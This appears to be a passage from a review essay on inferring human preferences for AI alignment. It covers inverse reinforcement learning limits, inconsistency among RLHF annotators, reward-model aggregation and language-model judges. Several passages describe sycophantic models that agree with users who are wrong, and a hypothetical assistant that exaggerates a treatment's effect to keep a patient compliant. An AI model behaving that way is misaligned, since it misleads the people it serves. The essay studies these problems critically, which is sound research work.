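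Researchers tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The computer had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Its error shrank steadily as the researchers replaced a model of near-perfect play with one that imitated the human players.

This case was easy because nobody doubted that the players were trying to land on the pad, leaving only the pad's position to infer. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

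The strongest negative results come from two Oxford researchers. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which errors in a planner are harmless. One of them is a wrong value of β, the number in the Boltzmann model that says how consistently a person picks the better option. If Ana is noisier than the observer thinks, all the gaps between her options will look too small by the same factor, and her ranking of plans will survive. (This would not help if she were noisier in some situations than in others.)

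Other errors are much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, considered an observer who is slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future. They measured the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it ranks all policies correctly and 0.5 means that it has almost nothing to do with the true reward function. They proved that an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, however small the mistake about discounting. The same is true of any mistake about how actions affect the world.

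Suppose an observer thinks that Ana values a reward one step away at 90% of an immediate one. He could add to her reward function a bonus of 90 for sitting down at the kitchen table and a penalty of 100 for getting up one step later. At 90%, the penalty is worth 90 when she sits down, so the two cancel and his predictions of her behaviour stay the same. He therefore cannot tell from her behaviour whether they belong in her reward function. But if her true figure is 95%, the reward function implies a net penalty of 5 for sitting down. If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, the net penalty would be 5,000, enough to outweigh any preference she has about cake.

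Few people would propose such a strange reward function, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such functions might avoid some of the trouble. It is hard to do this without also ruling out the true reward function. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between two sets of numbers, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. This objection is fair in general but matters little for the position of a landing pad.

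The results show that an almost correct planner guarantees very little without further assumptions about the reward function. They do not show how large the errors would be for ordinary people and sensible reward functions. Measuring that would take experiments on harder questions than choosing where to land. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers can never eliminate either the ambiguity or the errors in their models, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

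In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that her average loss, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero as she learns. An observer can then identify her favourite fairly well by guessing whatever she chose last. But no method can reliably recover how much she prefers it, because she might settle on thrillers whether she finds comedies slightly worse or unbearable.

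Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if she instead follows the Boltzmann model and her estimates of her own rewards become accurate, counting her choices is enough to recover the sizes too, because the model converts choice rates into utility gaps. The observer sees only her choices in either case, so the extra information comes entirely from the assumption about her errors.

### How people read one another

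Yet people work out what others want every day. A colleague who sees Ana run after a bus that is pulling away assumes she wants to catch it. Cognitive scientists have modelled this ability as planning in reverse. Rawat and Rust describe research in which observers assume that a person weighs the downsides of an action against its rewards, based on beliefs that may be false, and then look for the wants and beliefs that best explain what the person did.

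Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers too. If people succeed in inferring preferences from behaviour, and often agree with one another about them, they must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Workable assumptions therefore exist and an ordinary brain can hold them, so a machine could presumably use them as well. The theorem shows that a system cannot infer preferences without such assumptions, but it gives no reason to think the task is hopeless.

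Machines can already infer preferences from behaviour where the necessary assumptions are easy to make. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%. Its developers could safely assume that travellers want to reach their destination and that most choose a fairly sensible route.

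People's success at judging what others want in everyday life is weaker evidence that they can do so in harder cases. Observers may agree only because they share the same biases. They also cannot confirm a guess about Ana's wants by seeing what she does next, because the rival explanations predict the same behaviour. People judge best when the other person resembles them and the situation is familiar. They can also ask when they are unsure, and their mistakes are usually easy to fix. If a friend throws out Ana's cake and she turns out to have wanted it, he can buy her another one.

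## Preference data in the training of language models

Developers can infer a preference from an annotator's choice between two chatbot answers only by assuming something about how she made it. They usually assume that she had a preference and reported it with some random error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that developers should test this assumption before they worry about how to combine different people's answers. If an annotator was guessing, for example, fitting a personal reward model to her choices would serve no purpose.

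### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues take their categories from survey research and the psychology of choice, including Converse's work on people who answer survey questions without having an opinion.

| Kind of answer | What the annotator is doing | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without having a preference | She rates the same item differently at different times | Leave it out or give it less weight |
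| Constructed preference | Judging by whatever stands out at that moment | She rates equivalent wordings differently | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misunderstanding the task, or applying a criterion the developer did not intend | She gives high marks to obvious failures, or groups of annotators use the criterion differently | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
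| Genuine preference | Reporting a view she holds | Her answers stay stable over time and across wordings, predict what she does and fit her related views | Train on it |

Most preference datasets lack the repeated questions that these tests need, but adding some costs little. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators make 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. Each annotator would see 100 items again, more than the 15 to 20 needed for a reasonable estimate of one person's consistency. Testing for constructed preferences takes more work because someone has to write equivalent wordings of the same question.

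Asking annotators the same question repeatedly does not reveal how they interpret its words. Suppose Ana and Ben must choose the more helpful answer to a user who tells a chatbot that her father has had a stroke. One answer explains the treatment and the other comforts her. Ana always picks the explanation because she thinks "helpful" means informative, while Ben always picks the comfort because he thinks it means supportive. Psychologists say that a question lacks measurement invariance when it measures different things in different people. To find such questions, researchers can interview annotators about how they read the instructions. They can also look for items that two groups answer differently even though their members otherwise score alike on the quality being measured.

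Ghafouri and colleagues would personalise the chatbot if Ana and Ben had different preferences, but clarify the question if they only interpreted a word differently. These cases can be hard to tell apart. If the developer tells both annotators that "helpful" means informative, they will probably agree, but Ben may still believe the chatbot ought to comfort the user. The clearer instruction would hide a disagreement about values. It would be safer to ask them which answer is more informative, which is more comforting, and which one the chatbot should send.

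### Identical answers, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues turned to a dataset from late 2023 for evidence that annotators contradict themselves. The dataset is described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models about topics of their own choosing. Participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Its position was recorded as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

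Some people happened to rate nearly the same prompt and answer more than once. In 136 of these pairs of ratings, about a fifth, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues hand-sorted the 44 of these cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

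One person typed "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 at different times, which counted as a non-attitude. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This counted as a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive. The artefacts included scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that merely repeated the user's words.

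The researchers chose these 44 cases because the scores disagreed, and left out everyone who rated an item the same way twice, so the 57% figure does not show how much preference data consists of non-attitudes. The one-in-five figure is closer to a rate, but it covers only people who happened to see near-duplicates.

The labels also rest on the researchers' judgment. Repeated ratings show that someone was inconsistent, but not why, so Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about each item. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting or a thank-you, so they labeled all 18 inconsistencies on such exchanges as non-attitudes. Because they used the content to assign the categories, some link between the type of content and the type of answer was inevitable, yet they cite the strong link as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

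PRISM's design suggests a more mundane explanation for some of the cases. Kirk and colleagues report a spike of scores at 50 from people who did not move the slider, and four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a 50. After the opening turn, participants also saw two answers at once from the same model, and these may occasionally have been identical. Someone who had just rated one answer might well have left the slider for an identical one where it was. The resulting score would be a bad measurement, but it wouldn't mean that she had no preference.

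### What people say they want from a chatbot

A genuine preference should predict what a person does. Kirk and colleagues could check this because they asked participants, before any conversation, how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, fluent, safe, creative and so on. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. These two sets of ratings agreed closely, except on safety, but both were only weakly related to what participants had said beforehand.

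People may say they care about safety because it sounds responsible, and then choose an answer for other reasons. But even a sincere survey answer might not predict someone's choices if she only asked the models for recipes, or found none of them safe. A better test would offer people a safe answer and a risky one on a subject where the difference matters. The close agreement between the later ratings is also weaker evidence than it appears, because people gave them in the same sitting, on similar sliders, and mostly chose high scores.

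Writing a chatbot's principles from a survey and training it on ratings could produce different chatbots, even if the same people answer the survey and give the ratings. No one has yet tested whether they do.

### The same request in other words

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were borderline by design. Nobody rated a prompt twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, with 673 cases of one person rating both prompts in a pair. They considered three of the pairs equivalent. For the other four, they decided in advance which prompt was worse.

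When the two prompts in a pair were equivalent, people rated them within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing the automatic shutdown. On the non-equivalent pairs, 7.9% of ratings put the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one.

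| Equivalent pair | Average ratings of the two prompts | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Taking an app apart to find security flaws | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Ghafouri and colleagues take the large differences as direct evidence of constructed preferences, but the averages suggest a more mixed picture. On the app prompts, people's ratings changed a lot but in both directions, so the wording hardly affected the average. Ordinary noise would produce the same pattern, and without exact repeats, nobody can tell how much these people's ratings would have changed with the same wording.

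Wording probably did matter for the reactor prompts, because one version scored 15 points higher on average. The difference may have a good reason, since a request to ignore alarms sounds reckless, while an engineer might want to maximise a reactor's output. Averaging over many annotators would remove the differences on the app prompts but not on the reactor prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that carelessness explains these results, because the dataset excludes people who failed attention checks. Excluding them helps, but someone can pass a few checks and still lose concentration over 150 prompts. In a follow-up survey, two of 15 participants (about 13%) rated equivalent prompts inconsistently.

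### Removing the inconsistent annotators

A developer could respond by dropping annotators who seem inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated this with PluriHarms and report that it flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. The simulation repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. According to their appendix, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts. The 18.6% seems to add the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

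Some of those flips would probably have happened anyway, because any two halves of the group will disagree about some borderline prompts. Comparing randomly chosen halves would show how many.

The filter also measures something other than whether people repeat themselves. It groups the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculates for each annotator

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected if her ratings were grouped at random

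An inconsistency score near 1 means that a rater's ratings of privacy prompts are no more alike than a random handful of her ratings. But privacy prompts can differ in how harmful they are, and PluriHarms deliberately ranges from innocent requests to dangerous ones. Suppose five prompts run from protecting one's own data to tracking a former partner. Ana rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while Ben rates all five 90. Ben's inconsistency is zero, the best possible score, even though Ana may be reading the prompts more carefully.

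This may help explain why the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Across all annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The filter therefore removes a more permissive group of annotators, and it is unclear how much noise it also removes.

Permissiveness can reflect real values. Li and colleagues found that annotators who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower harm ratings, and that those with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. These and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when interactions between them were included. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, such traits also hardly predict who counts as inconsistent. The filter therefore probably doesn't exclude any one demographic group, though it could still exclude a point of view.

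Repeating some prompts a week later would help show whether dropping the permissive annotators removes noise or takes sides in a disagreement. It would be taking sides if they gave the same lenient ratings both times, and removing noise if their ratings varied. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model, and the answer will depend partly on whose judgments the model should reproduce.

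### How often annotators agree

Annotators who never contradict themselves can still contradict one another. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. If they had tossed coins, the figures would have been 50% and 25%. Researchers often express agreement as kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance:

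(71.4 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.43

Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts.

Other recent agreement rates vary with the task. Annotators in *TaP* (2025), who could also declare a tie, agreed on nearly 80% of 300 items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. That is well above chance, since five people picking at random from more than two labels would all agree at most about 1% of the time.

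The rubrics study treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on its labels, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. The limit may be higher, for the same reason that a model can predict Ana's choices correctly more often than she repeats them. If the experts are equally reliable on every pair, the limit is about 83%.

Question format also affects agreement. Kirk and colleagues asked for ratings because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse, and because ratings show how strongly people feel. They accepted that rating is a more demanding task and that ratings are harder to compare between people, since one person's 80 may be another's 60.

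Raters can reasonably disagree. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts rated empathy in conversations and disagreed often enough that the paper advises against treating expert labels as the truth. It recommends checking whether a language model agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another.

### What a 75% vote can hide

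Suppose 75% of judgments favour answer A over answer B. Every annotator may be torn and pick A three times out of four, or three quarters of the annotators may always pick A while the rest always pick B. A reward model trained on the pooled votes gives A the same lead in both cases. Agreement between annotators doesn't distinguish the cases either, because two people drawn at random will agree 62.5% of the time in both. Only asking the same annotators the same question again can distinguish them, because torn annotators will match their own earlier answers 62.5% of the time, while annotators with fixed preferences will always match theirs.

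A chatbot that always gives answer A will suit most people fairly well if everyone is torn, but it will let down the same quarter of users every time if the population is divided. PRISM suggests how common such division might be. In its American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite in the opening round, where people usually compared four models.

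Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. They proved that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks the options by Borda count, a well-known voting rule with well-known quirks. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its rivals.

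Their main example concerns the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. A version with three annotators and four answers illustrates the voting rule. Answer A is well written but omits the grant. Answer B is well written and explains the grant. Answers C and D explain it badly. Ana and Ben, who don't qualify for the grant, rank the answers A, B, C, D. Chloe, who needs it, ranks them B, C, D, A.

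If the dataset contains only answers A and B, A wins two comparisons out of three and gets the higher score. If C and D are added, A wins two thirds of its comparisons with each of the other three answers, for an average of 67%. B wins only a third of its comparisons with A but all of its comparisons with C and D, for an average of 78%. The reward model now gives B the higher score, although people's preferences between A and B have not changed.

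Ana could restore A to first place by falsely ranking B last, which would lower B's average to 56%. Annotators may not scheme like this, but they sometimes override their own judgment when they believe they are teaching a machine, according to research reviewed in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues.

Borda count also ignores how much each answer matters to people. If reading about the grant takes Ana and Ben a few seconds, while Chloe can't afford college without it, B has the higher average utility no matter how many comparisons it loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. But they also found that if hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every option, the learned ranking will usually be right. That condition better describes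 one annotator who is torn between answers than a population whose members disagree with each other.

Combining judgments made under different instructions can cause the same trouble as combining judgments from different people. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

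| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the cautious version, they trained the model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, and judged the answer by the bottom of its range. An answer that is very helpful but harmful gets a wide range, and so a low cautious score. The ranges also showed that the data were mixed. In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the separate halves, but only 53% for the combined data. A developer can infer from a low figure that something is missing from the data, but not whether it is the annotators' values, moods or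 instructions.

### Fitting the annotators to the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer in a way that fits a given formula, whereas developers usually look for a formula that fits how people answer. Their participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared pairs of short paths.

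In these comparisons, the "partial return" formula predicts that people prefer the path that collected more points, while the "regret" formula predicts that they prefer the path that reflects better decisions. For example, winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket may have been a bad decision either way.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer fit to partial return? | Closer fit to regret? |
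|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's score under the formula | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to apply the formula | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly | Too little to rule out chance |

The ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question written to encourage a third formula unintentionally made people's answers fit the regret formula significantly better. With about ten people per group, the experiments could easily have missed moderate effects.

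In most of the experiments, reward functions learned from the adjusted answers led to near-perfect play more often. The clearest exception came from teaching people partial return and testing them in the same game. Their answers fitted the formula better, but the reward functions learned from them were worse.

Hatgis-Kessell's team could tell which changes helped because they had taught participants the true reward function. Researchers have no such standard for checking people's comparisons of chatbot answers. Better instructions will help them measure an annotator's view more accurately if that view was already settled and the old question was vague, but may supply a view to an annotator who had no settled one. For example, guidelines that tell annotators to prefer cautious medical advice would make them more consistent and bring them into closer agreement, but the data would then record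 the developer's policy. The developer may have good reasons for the policy, but can't cite the data as evidence that people prefer caution.

Giving groups of annotators different but equally reasonable instructions would help to tell these cases apart. If the groups' answers largely agree, the annotators probably had a view already. If each group's answers follow its own instructions, the answers come mostly from the instructions.

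### When language models make the comparisons

Paying people to compare responses is expensive, so developers increasingly use language models instead. *TaP*, a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports that models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. Models agreed with people between about 80% and 90% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that the models reliably reflect human preferences.

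The agreement between people and models supports that conclusion for the kinds of items the study tested. The agreement among models adds little support, because models with similar training may share the same biases. Ghafouri and colleagues note that earlier research found that model judges favour longer answers and answers in certain positions.

Model judges also match human labels best when people agree with each other, which is when the judges are least needed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a model matched the human label 93% of the time on a two-way judgment and 63% of the time on a finer scale when all five people agreed, and it did worse when they disagreed. Some of that decline is unavoidable, since a three-to-two vote could easily have gone the other way with five different people.

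Developers still need human judgments. They can train models on mathematics and code by checking the results, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers still use preference data for safety, for personalisation and wherever people dispute what a good answer is. Developers also need human answers to check whether a model used as a judge is reliable. If people answer at random, the judge will only look worse than it is. A bias that people share is more dangerous, because a model that copies it will agree with them more often and appear more trustworthy.

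## Whether measured preferences are the right target

Even if developers removed the shared biases and had an accurate, stable record of what everyone prefers, they would still have to decide whether an AI system should act on those preferences. Someone might want something that harms other people, or that they would stop wanting if they knew more.

### Wanted and good

In 2017, Sotala argued that more psychologists should work on AI safety, partly to find out what human values are. A critic replied that this was a job for philosophers. The critic argued that people's beliefs are weak evidence of what is good, and that a safe AI system should do what is right even if a corrupt government or a racist public wants something else. This objection is about whether a system should give people what they want, even when we know what that is. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about a separate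 question, whether we can infer what people want from their behaviour.

Sotala answered that philosophers had worked on ethics for 2,500 years without agreeing on a theory that would be safe to program into a machine. He suspected that explicit principles would never be enough. Nobody can write a rule that defines even a simple concept like "man" without exceptions, yet people use such concepts easily and machines can learn them from examples. If morality is similar, a machine would have to learn it partly from people's moral judgments.

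Sotala also argued that ethics already depends on what people accept. A philosopher proposes a theory, others criticize it, and it gains acceptance if it withstands their criticism. He saw no other way to establish a moral truth, since nobody can test one by experiment. He meant acceptance by people who have studied the question closely, not a poll of the public.

The critic pointed out that physics also advances by winning agreement, yet nobody would do physics by studying the psychology of physicists. Sotala accepted this description of physics, but the comparison supports the critic more. Physicists' agreement counts as evidence because their experiments could have produced different results. Someone who doubts a moral theory should examine the arguments for it, just as they would examine the experiments behind a result in physics.

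Psychology can still inform those arguments. Philosophers test moral theories largely against intuitions about cases, such as whether it is permissible to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Psychologists can find out how common an intuition is and whether it changes with details that should not matter. But deciding which details should not matter takes a moral judgment, as it did with the names on the résumés.

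Sotala's reply also changes the question from what people prefer today to whether a theory would survive years of expert criticism, and we can't answer the new question with an annotator's ratings.

Another commenter, who did not believe in moral truth, asked why anyone should care about a consensus. The commenter wanted to convert all matter in the universe into whatever yields the most total utility, and thought any compromise with other people's values would be a disaster by comparison. Sotala replied that if everyone insists on an AI system that serves only their own values, they will race to build one, and each of them will probably lose. That is a good reason to bargain, though it has nothing to do with whether the bargain is morally right. It is also a reason to measure preferences, since people can't strike a good bargain without knowing what the others want.

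### Axioms in place of observations

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that alignment should rely less on observed human behaviour. They call alignment "empirical" if its target comes from such behaviour and "prescriptive" if it comes from axioms fixed in advance. They mainly oppose using observed behaviour before a system's release, as RLHF does, because training then mixes any bias in the data with everything else the model has learned. They object less to inspecting and correcting a finished system.

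Collecting more data does not remove most of the biases that Rodemann and colleagues list. Annotators may differ from users, people who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree, and some people favour whichever option comes first or last. Rodemann and colleagues also describe a problem they call reflexivity, which is that people react to systems trained on their behaviour. If an annotator has learned from chatbots what a good answer looks like, her ratings partly reflect the chatbots' influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that satisfying expressed preferences is a poor test, because a system can pass it by changing what people want.

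Another of their arguments is less relevant here. They argue that human preferences are a sample skewed towards whatever matters to humans, borrowing from cosmology the idea that observers can only see a universe that allows observers to exist. That skew may handicap a system meant to make scientific discoveries. They mention AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying human games and surpassed a version that had studied them. But AlphaGo Zero could rely on the rules of Go to define winning, and no rules define which job is better for Ana. A sample skewed towards what matters to humans is appropriate if the aim is to find out what humans want.

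Rodemann and colleagues argue for axioms on the grounds that people are better at stating them than at following them. Most people agree that preferences should be transitive, and they break the rule mainly when they have lost track of their earlier choices. To prevent this, the researchers recommend having a computer work out what follows by transitivity after each answer and never ask about those pairs. If Ana prefers contract A to B and B to C, the computer records that she prefers A to C.

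This requires fewer questions and guarantees a consistent ranking, but only because the computer never asks the questions that could reveal an inconsistency. Suppose Ana prefers C to A and A to B, but said "B over C" by mistake. The computer will rank A above C without asking her to compare them, so she gets no chance to correct the ranking.

Some cycles in people's choices are probably accidents, as the experiments on mistakes suggest. The case for imposing the independence axiom is much weaker, because many people reject the axiom once they see reasons to break it.

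Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their argument with two decoding strategies for GPT-2 XL, an older language model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the decoding strategy is the rule for choosing one. The MAUVE score, which they class as empirical, measures how closely the generated text resembles human writing. The QText score, which they class as prescriptive, is the harmonic mean of coherence and variety, so coherent but very repetitive text scores badly.

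| | Contrastive search | DoubleExp |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to human writing (MAUVE) | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| Coherence and variety (QText) | 89.7 | 82.2 |
| Judgments that it was more coherent | 48% | 16% |
| Judgments that it was more fluent | 28% | 10% |

People sided with QText except in the judgments where they saw no clear difference. This is a useful warning that people may not like the text that most resembles their own. But it is an odd argument against measuring preferences, because Rodemann and colleagues used human preferences to decide which score was better, while MAUVE used only samples of what people write. A score that ranked the two strategies at random would also have agreed with the human judges half the time, although Rodemann and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings.

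They anticipate the reply that axioms need testing against people's reactions, but would treat such tests as a secondary check because the reactions may be biased too. That is reasonable for an axiom with some independent support, but QText's main support in this example was that people liked the results.

Somebody also has to choose the axioms. Rodemann and colleagues think it is easy to find axioms of rational preference that have broad social consensus, but this is a claim about what people endorse, so testing it takes a survey. Consistency axioms also leave most decisions open; for example, Ana can have transitive preferences whichever job she takes.

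Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose more substantive principles. They argue that an AI system should aim to be competent, which means solving the user's actual problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Their best evidence against relying on approval is sycophancy. People say they want honest answers but reward agreement, so models trained on users' approval learn to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Developers can test factual accuracy against events and forecasts without relying on approval.

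This scheme has to require honesty because a system judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies. For example, it might exaggerate how well a treatment works so that the patient keeps taking it. Kazeev and Phan would let the system choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does, but not make things up.

Limits like these seem sensible and would give a developer who adopted them good reason to ignore some preference data. But an assistant can be honest, accurate and law-abiding without having any information about whether Ana would rather have more money or more time at home. Kazeev and Phan accept that the user's goal determines what counts as success. They also defend their limits as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they want, which is itself a claim about preferences.

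The principles a person endorses may reveal little about which outputs they will like. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reanalyzed the PRISM conversations, in which people stated their priorities before rating chatbot answers. Their relative priorities matched the overall pattern of qualities they saw in the answers, but on average had almost no relation to the measurable text features meant to represent those qualities. More specific statements were more useful. What people said they wanted in an answer's length helped show how much weight they gave to length.

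### Reasons and roles

Preferences also leave out people's reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept because it conveys only that one thing is better than another, whereas concepts such as honesty, beauty and health also describe what is good about a thing. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates her options under several of these richer concepts, weighs the results against one another where she can, and then acts. Ana might judge both jobs on security, interest and family life, and weigh these differently at 45 than at 25. Her preference could then reverse without any change in what she thinks makes a job secure or interesting.

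They conclude that preferences are evidence about values but should not be the target. They argue that RLHF already works this way in practice. An annotator who picks the more helpful answer is usually judging how well each answer does a particular job, not reporting which one she would like to receive. She might privately prefer the funnier one.

What people would enjoy can conflict with what they think an AI should do once they consider everyone's interests. Suppose developers ask people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, this doesn't show whether people think the chatbot should generate them. There might be a good case for giving copyright holders a veto.

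In their view, each AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A good assistant does not pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard, and it refuses to harm others on its user's behalf. If Ana asked for a rival job offer to be invented so she could get a higher salary, an assistant that simply matched her preferences would invent one. An assistant that followed agreed standards would presumably refuse, because employers have no reason to agree to a rule that allows such lies.

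This proposal requires more measurement. The assistant must still learn what Ana wants, because the standards only govern how it helps her. Developers need people to judge whether particular outputs meet the standards, and those people may interpret the standards differently. Researchers must also find out which standards people accept. That may be easier than ranking outcomes, because there are far fewer standards than outcomes and people have practice arguing about standards. But people can accept the same standard and still disagree about what it requires, as Ana and Ben did about "helpful".

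*What are human values* (2024) describes one attempt to find such standards. Participants judged which values were wiser in situations such as giving advice about abortion, and the researchers combined their judgments into a "moral graph". Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, even though nobody had defined who counted as an expert. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and about 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. These figures show that people liked the process, but they don't show whether it would produce the same graph a month later or with different wording.

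Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values could negotiate fairly and still agree on something bad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour demanding theories of agreement, under which a standard needs a justification that nobody affected could reasonably reject. This requirement answers the objection, but only by relying on a judgment about what is reasonable, which researchers cannot make by counting who agrees. Where people have not reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the one they would hypothetically reach, but researchers cannot observe a hypothetical agreement.

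### What people would want if they knew more

If Ana chooses a job because of a false belief, her assistant should presumably consider what she would choose if she knew the truth. Idealised preferences extend this idea to what she would choose if she knew every relevant fact and had unlimited time to reflect.

Surveys cannot directly observe what people would prefer if they were fully informed and had thought at length, because nobody is in that position. Researchers can tell Ana one fact and see whether her answer changes, but they cannot tell her everything. If she spent ten years thinking about the question, her views might also change for reasons unrelated to being better informed.

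Some researchers work on more modest versions. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) considers people who could inform themselves, but for whom doing so takes effort. It proves that adding bets to standard methods of collecting prices and votes can sometimes recover preferences, though a negative result limits the approach. The proofs assume that people start with the same beliefs, and the paper leaves tests on real people to later work. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a language model guide users through a reflective conversation to clarify their values. It cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. More stable answers would be useful, but the conversation could also create an opinion and then stabilise it.

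People's preferences can change for reasons other than better information. Someone living under oppression may learn to want less, and someone who takes up painting may come to value it for its own sake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the later preferences in such cases need not be better informed than the earlier ones. Deciding which should count therefore requires a standard other than how well informed they are. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about economists who exclude choices made under addiction, since nothing in a list of preferences shows which choices to exclude.

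*On the limits of idealized values* examines the theory that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. Its author had treated this theory as a best guess, but came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard, citing circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Indeterminacy matters most for measurement. Suppose Ana would choose the remote job after reading a hundred biographies of parents, and the office job after reading a hundred biographies of engineers. If both count as good ways to reflect, there may be no fact about which job the ideal Ana prefers for an instrument to measure.

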